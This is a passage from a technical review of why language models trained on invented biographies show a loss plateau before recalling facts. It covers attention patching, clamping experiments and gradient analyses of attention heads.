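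Allen-Zhu and Li had shown that a model can memorize facts without being able to answer questions about them. They trained a model on a single biography per person, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about some of the people, and tested it on questions about the others. The model could reproduce the biographies, but its accuracy on the test questions was close to zero, and neither a larger model nor longer training helped. Accuracy rose sharply when each person's biography appeared in several wordings or with its sentences shuffled.

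Their probes suggest why. After training on varied text, a nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the model's activations at the name. After training on one fixed biography per person, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. A model can complete the fourth sentence of a fixed biography by recognizing the third, without looking anything up under the name. A dataset without variety might therefore never produce the recall circuit that researchers found by dissecting real models. A study of how that circuit forms needs varied templates for this reason as much as for the test.

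The held-out templates are still a fairly easy test. The model only has to complete a type of sentence it has seen thousands of times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's questions required it to use the fact in a new format.

### Attribute loss and the no-knowledge baseline

Zucchet and colleagues measure knowledge by the attribute loss, the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the attribute value. If the value consists of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $c$ is the text before it, then

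$$L_{\text{attr}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p(a_j \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}) = -\ln p(a_1 \dots a_m \mid c)$$

Summing makes the measure independent of how the tokenizer splits a value. A four-token university name and a two-token one count the same if the model assigns them equal probability. Alongside the loss, attribute accuracy measures how often the model's top prediction for an attribute is correct.

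The no-knowledge baseline for an attribute with $n$ equally common values is $\ln n$.

| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Location | 800 | 6.7 |
| Company | 500 | 6.2 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Major | 100 | 4.6 |
| Average | | 6.8 |

The number of dates matches 200 years of 12 months with 31 days each. If the tokenizer splits a date into month, day and year, the three parts contribute 2.5, 3.4 and 5.3, which add up to the same 11.2.

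An average loss of 6.8 is equivalent to guessing among roughly 880 equally likely answers. Guessing whole values would be right about 0.3 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent. In Allen-Zhu and Li's original data, the employer determines the employer's city, so if the employer came first in the text, a model could often predict the city from the employer alone, and the baseline loss would be lower.

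Having a calculated baseline makes a flat loss much more informative than it would otherwise be. Suppose a model had learned a tenth of the people perfectly and was guessing for everyone else. Its average loss would be 6.1. If it had learned everyone's major and nothing more, the loss would be 6.0. Either would show up clearly on a plot, so a loss that stays at 6.8 is evidence against the idea that the model is quietly working through the population person by person, or attribute by attribute. (Confident wrong answers about some people could in principle cancel out real knowledge of others, but they would have to do so almost exactly, and for a long time.)

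### The three phases

In the first phase, the attribute loss falls quickly to about the baseline. An untrained model spreads its probability over the entire vocabulary, so it has to learn that "is a native of" comes before a place, which places occur in the data, and how common they are. It can learn all of this without using the names.

During the plateau that follows, the loss stays near 6.8 while the model continues to train on biographies, each containing six facts it could learn. In the third phase, the loss falls steeply again as the model learns about individuals. Because the measurement uses held-out templates, the drop shows that the model is acquiring knowledge rather than memorizing sentences.

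The height of the plateau suggests that the model still treats everyone alike, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* supports this with a different method. The paper compares a checkpoint from the plateau with one from the end of training by having both complete test sentences and measuring how varied their answers to each template are. The answers were more concentrated on the plateau, so the model was responding to the template and largely ignoring the name in it.

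### A longer plateau for more people

Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of invented people and found that the plateau lengthened almost in proportion.

Near-linear growth means that each person appears about the same number of times before the plateau ends, regardless of population size. If training uses $B$ biographies per step and the plateau lasts $T$ steps, each of $N$ people appears $TB/N$ times on average, which is constant when $T$ is proportional to $N$. As an invented example, suppose each batch has 100 biographies and the plateau lasts 1,000 steps for 10,000 people. Each person then appears 10 times on average. For 40,000 people, linear growth predicts a plateau of 4,000 steps, so the average is still 10.

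Zucchet and colleagues offered two possible explanations. One is a saddle point in the loss, a region where the gradient is close to zero although some directions lead further down. Gradient descent crosses such a region slowly because its step size depends on the gradient. A larger population could plausibly prolong this, since each person's examples contribute a smaller share of each step. The other explanation is that the model needs several exposures to each individual before it can associate anything with the name.

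The constant number of repetitions seems to favour the need for repeated exposure, but it doesn't rule out a saddle point. At a saddle point, the model could be held back by a problem that affects its recall of every person, such as attention that does not yet focus on names, and fixing it would help with everyone at once. If repetition is the bottleneck, each person has a separate threshold. But everyone appears equally often in this dataset, so the model would reach all the thresholds at about the same time, and the loss curve would look much the same.

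Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that breaks the symmetry, such as making some people much more common than others or giving a model attention patterns from a later checkpoint. Zucchet and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment. In his November 2025 talk, Zucchet attributes the plateau mainly to the slow formation of focused attention, a shared mechanism.

### How much depends on the setup

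The three phases persisted when Zucchet and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), batch size and model size. This check was needed because a badly chosen learning rate can also produce a plateau.

Other groups have since tested how varied wording affects this kind of learning. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* used its own set of 100,000 people, with five attributes and 100 templates for each attribute. Some templates are very roundabout, such as one that reveals a person's university through the tag on a golden retriever's collar. The researchers trained Pythia-160M, which is almost four times as large as the model in the original experiment, on one biography per person, five per person, or a random number that averaged five.

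The plateau appeared in all three cases, but the models had learned very different things by the end. With five biographies per person, the model predicted the first token of the answer correctly about 95 percent of the time on both training and test biographies. With one, it reached 96 percent on the training text but only 15 percent on the test text. So a plateau also precedes learning that is mostly memorization. This counts against any explanation that ties the plateau specifically to learning facts independently of their wording, and suggests that the difficult step is using the name, or some other rare detail, at all.

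The same paper attributes the delay to how often words occur. With 100,000 people and 100 templates per attribute, the model trains on the average template 1,000 times as often as on the average person. This ratio rises in proportion to the number of people, which fits the near-linear growth of the plateau, although the paper did not vary that number to test this explanation.

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reproduces the stage-wise learning of facts in a much smaller experiment without biographies. The researchers inserted 100 pairs of tokens, each a "source" and its "target", into random background sequences of 50 tokens. The background came from ten templates, which differed in their statistical patterns, the positions of the pair, or both. The transformer has four layers and vectors of only 32 numbers. Each source is a single token, so the model has no name to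 assemble, and name grouping therefore can't be the only reason that facts come late, at least at this scale.

Behnia and colleagues also found that the more templates a fact appeared in, the longer the model took to recall it in those templates, though the effect was minimal when only the positions varied. With too little variety, however, the model could fail to recall a fact in templates that were new for that fact, no matter how long it trained. When training was short, an intermediate amount of variety worked best. They traced the slowdown to the output layer, which turns the final vector into token scores. When they kept that layer fixed and trained the rest, high variety no longer delayed recall. Explanations of slow learning based only on attention may therefore be incomplete.

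Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) reused the 25 templates and their 20/5 split in a study of fine-tuning, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Their eight-layer transformer learned to recall all the facts in its training data even though it has no feed-forward layers, which do the lookup in the standard account. Evidently a model trained without these layers can store the facts elsewhere, so the biography task alone does not force a network to form the circuit found in Pythia or GPT-J.

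### What the biographies leave out

Training only on invented biographies isolates factual recall, which makes the results easier to interpret but limits how far they generalize. A model trained on web text learns grammar, copying, arithmetic and much else at the same time as facts. Some of this may build attention patterns that recall can reuse, which would shorten or remove the plateau, but it could also interfere with learning facts. Behnia and colleagues found that making either the background patterns or the facts more complex delayed the learning of both. Biographies with fixed templates can reveal little of this interaction. Real facts are also related to each other, and some appear more often than others, unlike the invented ones. Zucchet lists as an open question whether the findings on data diversity carry over to more realistic settings.

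Some evidence from realistic training differs from the biography results. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that inserted fictional facts at intervals into a language model's pretraining. The model learned a little from each exposure and then forgot some of it, so its knowledge changed gradually, with no sudden emergence. The two findings may be compatible, because a model in the middle of pretraining has probably already formed the attention patterns for recall and only needs to store new facts. If so, the plateau occurs when a model learns its first facts, and an experiment that adds facts later would not show it.

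Testing this would require following invented people through natural-text training from the start. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) comes close in its design. It trains models on biographies alone and also on web text with the biographies of 20,000 people scattered through it as separate documents. The people fall into nine equal groups, whose biographies the model sees 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, so one can relate recall to the exact number of exposures. The paper studies training with four-bit numbers, which slows the acquisition of rare facts. Its recall test reuses a template from training, however, so a good score could reflect memorized sentences. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides fictional documents that vary more naturally than templates allow, and proposes repeating the measurements of Zucchet and colleagues on them.

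## Changing attention during training

The biography experiments left two possible explanations for the plateau. An obstacle common to all the people may hold the model back, such as attention that does not yet focus on names, or the model may need to see each person several times before it can learn anything about them. Observing attention and loss can't distinguish these explanations, because both measurements change during the same training run. Several groups have therefore given models better or worse attention patterns during training and checked whether the plateau gets shorter or longer.

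### Training with borrowed attention patterns

Zucchet and colleagues call their version attention patching. It has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on the biographies in the usual way and save checkpoints.
2. Go back to the initial weights of the reference model and start training a second model from them.
3. Show both models the same biographies. In every layer, the chosen reference checkpoint computes its attention patterns, and the second model uses these instead of its own.
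4. Train the second model on its own prediction errors, but block the gradient at the borrowed patterns so that the reference stays as it was.

The second model still has to learn its embeddings, feed-forward layers and value matrices, but not its attention patterns. It receives 64 of these for each biography, one per head across eight layers of eight heads, so its own queries and keys have no effect.

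The researchers varied the reference checkpoint from 0 to 16,000 training steps. If the plateau is the time a model needs to form good attention patterns, patterns from later checkpoints should make learning faster. They did make learning faster, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints taken during the plateau, when the reference model's loss was barely changing. The second model had no plateau when it was given patterns from after the reference model's plateau.

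The earliest checkpoints, at steps 500 and 1,000, were an exception to the trend. Their attention patterns were significantly worse than those of an untrained model, which spreads its attention almost evenly. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the model first learning to predict how common each answer is. This requires distinguishing sentences that call for a city from those that call for a university, so the model shifts attention away from the name and toward the words that express the relation. As an invented example, if an untrained head gives the name 20 percent of its weight and early training reduces this to 5 percent, the name then contributes a quarter as much to the prediction, and the error signal that returns to it through this head shrinks in the same proportion.

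*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* gives a similar theoretical account. It shows that in a simplified one-layer model, attention to a token and the strength of the associations stored for that token grow together. Template words are much more common than names, so their associations form first and they receive attention first. The model's early tendency to ignore names would then be a normal result of learning the easy part of the task.

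Zucchet and colleagues also started the patching later in training. In one variant, the reference checkpoint comes from the step at which patching begins, which freezes the model's attention while everything else continues to learn. The patterns still differ between biographies because the frozen copy computes them for each one. This variant is closer to ordinary training, since the borrowed patterns and the rest of the weights have the same history. The researchers report that this variant and a full grid of starting points and reference checkpoints both confirmed the main result. Switching to borrowed patterns mid-run raised the loss at first, though less when they also reset the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients. They used one random seed here because they had found little variation between five seeds in their main experiment.

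### What the attention looks like meanwhile

Patching shows that the attention patterns improve during the plateau, but not how. To find out, Zucchet and colleagues measured attention at two places where the standard account of recall predicts a recognizable pattern.

The first is name grouping, which Zucchet and colleagues measured as the first-layer attention from a name's last token to its other tokens, averaged over heads, 512 sequences and the name's repetitions in each biography. This attention appeared within a few hundred steps, long before the plateau ended, so a delay in forming it is unlikely to explain the plateau. They suspect that the early timing may be specific to their data, where grouping the name also helps the model predict which sentence template comes next.

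Extraction takes longer. They measured attention from the position that predicts an attribute to the name, and compared it with attention to the surrounding text. They used only the first token of each attribute because later tokens require less recall. For example, after "Erasmus", a model can fill in the rest of "Erasmus University, Rotterdam" without knowing whose university it is. Attention to the name was low in the first phase of training, as the poor patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 suggest, and then rose throughout the plateau. In the first layers, the position that predicts the attribute kept attending to the surrounding text, which is consistent with Geva and colleagues' finding that the relation takes a separate route.

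A third measurement tracked how concentrated attention was, regardless of where it went. For a position that can read $t$ tokens, this was the entropy of the attention weights divided by $\ln t$. It equals 1 when attention is perfectly even and 0 when a single token receives all of it. Attention started out even and gradually became more concentrated, with a slight further increase in concentration around the end of the plateau.

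Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that these curves track only attention weights, which indicate how strongly a head reads a position. The head's output also depends on the value vector at that position. A weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 20 contributes more than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. They suggest that a model could make slow progress without good attention by enlarging the values at the name. The measurements are also correlational. Rising attention to names could make recall possible, or it could result from the model having begun to store something useful under each name.

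### Toy tasks where the right pattern is known

In the biographies, nobody knows the ideal attention pattern exactly, so Zucchet and colleagues had to borrow one from a trained model. Gopalani and Hu worked with a task where the ideal pattern follows from the definition. Their one-layer transformer outputs sums of neighbouring numbers, so each output should attend to the two numbers it adds (or to one, for the first output, which is a copy). They define an attention progress measure,

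$$P = \frac{\sum_{(t,s)\in R} |A_{t,s}|}{\sum_{t,s} |A_{t,s}|}$$

where $R$ is the set of position pairs that the task requires and $A_{t,s}$ is the attention with which position $t$ reads position $s$. This is the share of attention that rose while their loss was still nearly flat. The absolute values are there because the main experiments use linear attention, which omits the softmax and so allows negative weights. Gopalani and Hu chose it because earlier work had blamed vanishing gradients in the softmax for abrupt learning. The plateau occurred anyway, though softmax attention made it longer.

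Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention at the required positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the first step made the model converge faster, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 kept it on the plateau much longer. The plateau also has a side effect they call representation collapse. Early in training, the model's internal vectors at different output positions become nearly parallel (a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction), and the model tends to output the same number repeatedly. With the factor of 10, the similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. This collapse resembles a model giving the same answer distribution for everyone in the biographies, although the two failures may have different causes.

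Without a softmax, the attention weights don't have to add up to one, so multiplying some of them by 10 also increases the total signal from those positions. Some of the faster learning could therefore come from the stronger signal rather than from a better distribution of attention.

Gopalani and Hu's second intervention avoids this problem. They fully trained a model, kept some of its components fixed at their final values, and retrained the rest from random weights. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key matrices, which together determine the attention pattern, the remaining layers learned the task quickly and without a significant plateau. Fixing the value and output matrices as well made learning slightly faster. The plateau remained when they instead fixed the feed-forward layer, or only the embeddings and the output layer, so the benefit came from the attention pattern.

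This asymmetry is some of the clearest evidence that attention can be the bottleneck. It may not fully carry over to facts, because the feed-forward layer in the toy task only has to learn one small addition table, which it reuses at every position. The biographies contain 384,000 separate facts, six for each of 64,000 people. The patching experiment indicates that good attention could remove the plateau there too, but the model could still have most of its learning left to do.

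Later work repeated the intervention on other tasks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and those three stay the same throughout training. For each output bit, the model has to learn which of the 560 possible sets of three inputs is the right one. Its loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and each drop came when the model learned the inputs for one more output bit. In the drop they examined most closely, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct inputs.

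Baherwani and colleagues then added a constant to the attention scores of the correct inputs before the softmax, so the weights still added up to one. The model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. They repeated this on a second task, in which each cell in a row of coloured cells changes according to its immediate neighbourhood. Plateaus were normally longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the added constant, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. Because this version keeps the total weight fixed, the result can be explained without a stronger overall signal.

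Steering attention can speed up learning during both factual-recall plateaus and grokking, even though the two delays have different causes, so its success doesn't show why attention was slow to form. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) steered attention towards a target pattern in a model that groks modular addition. A pattern taken from a trained model accelerated learning nearly as much as the ideal one. In that setting, attention was slow to form because the feed-forward layer had already memorized the training answers, leaving almost no error to correct the attention. In contrast, a model on the factual-recall plateau, at the no-knowledge baseline, still makes large errors on every attribute.

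### An earlier method: clamping parts of a circuit

The idea of holding part of a circuit fixed throughout training comes from work on induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) took inspiration from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to switch neurons on and off with light. They trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on short sequences. Each sequence contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The model has to give the matching label. Because the labels change from one sequence to the next, it has to copy the answer from the prompt.

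The model first plateaued at 50 percent accuracy, where it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt but not how to tell which was correct. Singh and colleagues then retrained it with various parts of the induction circuit clamped, forcing their activations to be correct from the start.

| Part clamped from the start | Effect on the loss curve |
| --- | --- |
| Attention of one first-layer head to the previous token | Still a plateau and a sudden drop, much as before |
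| The whole first-layer step | Still a sudden drop, but lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a quick drop |
| First-layer step and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
| Attention of the induction head to the correct label | A smooth decline with no plateau |

The last row is the nearest precedent for attention patching. Giving the model the right attention pattern removed the plateau, and the model only had to learn to copy the label. The other rows show that no single part was responsible for the plateau. Singh and colleagues concluded that it arises from the interaction of the first-layer step, the matching in the induction head, and the copying.

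They illustrate this with a toy model in which three quantities must be learned together because only their product affects the loss. In the simplest case, each quantity is a single number and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this product is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times as large. When all three numbers are exactly zero, the gradient is zero for each of them, and that point is a saddle point. Each part learns slowly because the others are not yet useful, so supplying some of them in working form lets the rest learn faster.

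The toy model also shows why measurements at checkpoints can mislead. Singh and colleagues trained it normally, and at each checkpoint set $b$ and $c$ to their correct values to see how good $a$ had become. Measured this way, $a$ appeared to develop abruptly. But when they clamped $b$ and $c$ throughout training, $a$ improved smoothly from the beginning. The sudden change came from the interaction of $a$ with $b$ and $c$, though the checkpoint measurements made it look like a change in $a$ alone. The rising attention to names in the biography model could be misread in the same way.

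Clamping weights proved less reliable than clamping activations. When Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer at the weights of a finished model, the second layer learned much faster if the finished model had started from the same random weights as the model being trained. Different runs write the same information to the residual stream in different directions, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read. Attention patterns mostly avoid this problem because they are defined over positions in the text. But Zucchet and colleagues always started the second model from the reference model's initial weights, so they did not test whether patterns from an unrelated run would work as well.

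In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), the same group later exchanged whole layers between checkpoints of a single training run. During the run, the model gradually stopped relying on the character-label pairings in its prompt. The exchanges showed that nearly all the relevant change was in the first layer. The model still copied a label from the prompt, but it chose which one using pairings stored in its weights.

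### Which heads matter?

Attention patching replaces all 64 patterns together, so it shows that good patterns are enough for fast learning, but not which heads are responsible. The extraction heads are the obvious candidates because attention to the name rises during the plateau, when name grouping is already in place. But heads that carry the relation and heads with no known function also change between the early and late checkpoints, so they may contribute too. Patching one layer or one head at a time would help identify which heads matter.

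Baherwani and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, though they intervened after training and studied other abilities. For each prompt, they found the first checkpoint that could complete it, then ran the previous checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with the later checkpoint's. Patching in the patterns of only the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. A single head was usually not enough. To continue a repeated string, for example, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and one that copies.

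This supports the idea that attention is also what real language models are missing, and that several heads have to develop together. It implies less about factual recall, because the tasks were repetition, pattern completion and working out which of two people receives something, all of which a model can solve from the prompt. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they were testing, so a comparison with 16 other heads would be useful, as in Xu's removal tests.

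Interventions of this kind also change the process they are meant to explain. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing one block of parameters hides how attention and values develop together across heads. In ordinary training, a head must learn which positions to attend to while the values it reads from them are still changing. Patching attention removes this difficulty, so a patched model's fast learning shows how much time good attention would save, but not how attention and values would have developed together.

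### A model without attention has the plateau too

Zucchet and colleagues also trained Hawk, a recurrent model, on the biographies. Instead of attention, it has a fixed-size memory that it updates with each token. Its loss went through the same three phases, which is evidence against the claim that the plateau depends on attention itself.

They answer that their argument is about assigning credit for errors. A recurrent model also predicts the birthplace some way after the name, so it has to learn to keep the name in memory. Before it learns this, its errors cannot effectively propagate back to the name. On this view, attention is how the transformer moves information between positions, and the plateau is the time any architecture needs to learn which information to move.

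The answer is reasonable, but the experiment with Hawk doesn't test it. The loss curves would also be similar if the delay had nothing to do with moving information, for instance if every architecture needed several encounters with each person. A stronger test would be to give a new recurrent model the memory control of a trained one, as attention patching does with attention patterns, and check whether the plateau disappears.

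Comparisons on Baherwani and colleagues' toy tasks suggest that how an architecture moves information affects how fast it learns. Three recurrent architectures (Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV) did worse than the transformer on both tasks. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through one learned matrix that is the same for every input, learned the task with 16 bits about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. A fixed matrix works well when the relevant positions never change, so it would be poorly suited to biographies, where names and attributes appear in different places.

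### Saddle point or repeated exposure?

The plateau continues well beyond the first 500 steps, although by then the data contain ample evidence that names predict attributes. This counts against the simplest argument for repeated exposure, which is that the data at first contain too little evidence that attributes belong to individuals. With 64,000 people and 128 biographies per step, each person has appeared once on average after 500 steps. Because the sampling is random, about 37 percent of those biographies, or some 23,500, describe someone who had already appeared. Each repeats six attributes that the model could have learned the first time. If there is a shortage, it is in how much gradient descent extracts from the evidence.

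A second version is that the model needs a certain number of exposures to each person before it can store anything about them. Zucchet and colleagues' patching experiment counts against this. The second model starts with no knowledge of anyone, so it would need those exposures too, but it has no plateau when it receives good attention patterns.

But by step 16,000, the reference model had already trained on about 32 biographies of each person, and its attention patterns depended on what it had learned from them. This leaves two ways to argue that exposure to the data matters.

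One possible explanation is that the patterns leak facts. A trained reference model has learned that a certain person studied statistics, and its heads might attend slightly differently to that name than to a chemist's. The second model could then get information about the answer from the 64 patterns. The design doesn't rule this out for patterns taken after the plateau. It is much less plausible for patterns taken during the plateau, when the reference model was still at the no-knowledge baseline and had almost no facts to leak. Those patterns were already improving, so leaked facts can't explain the whole benefit.

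The other possibility is that good attention requires repeated exposure. The reference model may have needed many biographies of each person to form its patterns, which the second model then received ready-made. Patching would then have moved the exposure to another model without removing the need for it. One could test this by using patterns from a reference model trained on entirely different people. If the plateau still disappeared, good attention could not require exposure to the people being learned.

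Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on eight groups of people, one after another. The model learned later groups more easily, and the researchers think this is likely because its attention patterns kept improving. They used patching to check the quality of these patterns, and explain that the patterns formed early because the model was training on fewer people at a time. This suggests that attention patterns learned from repeated encounters with some people also work for others. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the embeddings and feed-forward layers also carried over from group to group.

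A plateau can also occur when the training data has no recurring individuals. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues analyzed a small model that receives a fresh random sequence at every step and has to compute its output from the last item alone. Attention initially gets no useful signal because the weights that process the item haven't learned anything, and those weights learn slowly because attention is spread over the whole sequence. As in the product $abc$, the progress of each depends on the other. Making one particular item appear more often shortened the plateau, even on test data without that repetition. Learning to process the frequent item gave attention an early signal, and better attention then helped with all the other items.

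This makes near-linear growth weaker evidence of separate thresholds for each person. If repetition speeds up the formation of shared attention, a larger population should slow it down, because each name comes up less often. The evidence therefore best fits an obstacle common to all the people, with repeated exposure supplying the signal that attention needs. Patching doesn't establish whether this obstacle is strictly a saddle point, because it shows how quickly a model learns once it has good attention and doesn't measure the gradient that ordinary training provides on the plateau.

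## How errors reach the right tokens: the gradient and the length of the plateau

A model given good attention patterns learns facts without a plateau. Tracing a prediction error backwards through an attention head shows why ordinary training takes so long to produce those patterns. The gradient through the head determines how much of the error reaches each token and which attention scores rise.

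### The gradient through one attention head

Suppose a model is about to predict "Shanghai" in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". An attention head at "of" attends to the earlier tokens with weights $\alpha_t$ and outputs $o = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is the value vector at position $t$. Backpropagation computes the error signal $g = \partial L/\partial o$, the direction in which moving $o$ would raise the loss $L$ fastest, so gradient descent pushes $o$ the opposite way.

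Since $o$ is a weighted sum, the chain rule gives each value a share of the error in proportion to its weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_t} = \alpha_t\, g$$

The feed-forward layers that should look up the person contribute to the value at the name, so the error that reaches them through this value shrinks by the same factor.

The attention scores $s_t$, which the softmax turns into weights, take one more step. Increasing a single weight would change the loss at a rate of $\partial L/\partial \alpha_t = g \cdot v_t$. But the weights add up to one, so raising one score also lowers every other weight. The softmax has the derivatives $\partial \alpha_u/\partial s_t = \alpha_u(\delta_{ut} - \alpha_t)$, where $\delta_{ut}$ is 1 if $u = t$ and 0 otherwise. Summing over all positions gives

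$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \sum_u (g \cdot v_u)\,\alpha_u(\delta_{ut} - \alpha_t) = \alpha_t\, g \cdot (v_t - o)$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same expression and calls it an advantage rule. A score rises only if the value at its position reduces the loss more than the attention-weighted average of all the values does.

In a context of 100 tokens, three of which form the name, uniform attention gives each token's value 1 percent of the error signal. The name gets 3 percent in total, and the other 97 percent goes to tokens that cannot identify the person. If the head puts 80 percent of its attention on the name, each name token receives about 27 percent, or 27 times as much as before, and each of the other tokens receives about 0.2 percent.

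To see what happens to the scores, suppose the values at the name have already become slightly useful, with $g \cdot v_t = -1$ there and 0 everywhere else.

| | Uniform attention | 80 percent on the name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error share of each name token | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Average usefulness, $g \cdot o$ | −0.03 | −0.80 |
| Score gradient, each name token | −0.0097 | −0.053 |
| Score gradient, each other token | +0.0003 | +0.0016 |

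Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, so the scores of the name tokens rise and the others fall. The name tokens' scores rise more than five times as fast when 80 percent of attention is on the name, even though the name is by then only slightly better than the average, which consists mostly of the name itself.

If all the values were the same, $v_t - o$ would be zero and no score would change, however large the error. In a freshly initialized model, the values differ randomly. The value at a name is then as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, so the gradients on the scores largely cancel out over many people. Attention can therefore learn to favour the name only once the values there have begun to reduce the error, and these values learn slowly while each receives 1 percent of the signal.

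The words around the name slow learning further. Agarwal and colleagues also derive the gradient for the value matrix, which all positions share. It is a sum, over all predictions, of the error signal combined with the attention-weighted average of the inputs. The matrix therefore learns from correlations between the error and that average, which under uniform attention consists mainly of words unrelated to the person. Zucchet and colleagues base their explanation for the biographies on this. Without an extraction circuit, errors spread over irrelevant tokens. Once the circuit exists, they suggest, it strengthens the correlation between the feed-forward layers' inputs and the errors that come back to them.

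The formula also explains why attention to names falls early in training, since the relation words become useful first. In the example, if three relation words have $g \cdot v_t = -1$ and the name has 0, the name tokens are worse than average and their scores fall. The fall stops once the model has learned how common each city is. The remaining error depends on the person, so the model can reduce it only by using the name.

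*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) described the same order of events in older translation models, which combined recurrent networks with one attention head. A model first learns which input words tend to occur with which output words, even if its attention stays uniform. Those associations then draw attention to the right words. To test this, Snell and colleagues trained models to copy a shuffled list of 40 words. When every list contained the same 40 words, averaging over the input gave the same result each time, so there were no associations to learn, and some of the 20 training runs failed. When they drew the 40 words from a pool of 60, all 20 runs succeeded. Biographies resemble the second case because the name varies from one text to the next, so a model can learn the association under uniform attention, although the signal is weak.

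### A toy model with one relevant token

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues reduced this dependence between values and attention to two equations. In their task, the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each with $d$ components, and the correct output is $W^* x_T$. The matrix $W^*$ is fixed but unknown to the model, which has to learn both that only the last vector matters and how to transform it. The model is

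$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

The model learns the matrix $W$, which stands in for the values and all later processing, and the $T$ attention scores in $a$. These scores don't depend on the input, so the model can learn to attend to tokens only by their position. Training minimizes the squared error, starting from $W = 0$ and uniform attention.

From this starting point, the irrelevant positions always share the same score, and $W$ always remains a multiple of $W^*$. Two numbers are then enough to describe the whole model. One is $\Delta a$, the lead of the relevant score over the others. The other is $w$, the size of $W$ in the direction of $W^*$, which should end up at $\sqrt{d}$. The relevant token receives attention $\alpha = 1/(1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta a})$. Its contribution to the output, $\alpha w$, still falls short by $r = \sqrt d - \alpha w$, while each irrelevant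 token contributes noise of size $n = (1-\alpha)w/(T-1)$. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two numbers change at the rates

$$\dot w = \frac{1}{d}\bigl[\alpha r - (1-\alpha)\,n\bigr], \qquad \dot{\Delta a} = \frac{w}{d}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(r + n)$$

In long sequences the noise $n$ is small, and what remains has the same structure as the gradient of the attention head. The weights learn at a rate proportional to $\alpha$, as values do. Attention doesn't change while $w$ is zero, because the transformed tokens are then all alike.

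Near the start, $\alpha$ is approximately $(1 + \Delta a)/T$. Dropping the small terms leaves a linear system:

$$\dot w = \lambda(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt d\, T}$$

Its solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$. At first, $w$ grows in proportion to $t$ and $\Delta a$ only in proportion to $t^2$. When $\lambda t = 0.1$, $w$ is 0.1 and $\Delta a$ is 0.005. By $\lambda t = 1$ they have reached 1.18 and 0.54, and each now makes the other grow faster. This feedback loop explains both the long plateau and the steep drop that ends it.

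Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues use the linear system to estimate how long the loss takes to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value:

$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt d\, T}{2}\, \ln\!\left(\varepsilon \sqrt d\, T\right)$$

With $d = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the plateau lasts about 16,600 units of time for a sequence of 512 tokens and about 7,600 for one of 256 tokens. Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau slightly more than twice as long, and so does quadrupling the dimension.

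The formula is more reliable for these ratios than for absolute times. In simulations of the toy model, the plateau lasted about $1.51\, T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, which confirms the dependence on $T$ and $\sqrt d$. But this fitted law gives only about 5,600 units for $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, a third of the estimate. The linear system underestimates how fast attention grows once $\Delta a$ is no longer small, because the softmax makes $\alpha$ grow like $e^{\Delta a}$. If one keeps the exponential, dividing one equation by the other gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$, so that $\dot w = \lambda e^{w^2/2}$. This grows explosively at

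$$\lambda t = \int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\, dw = \sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$$

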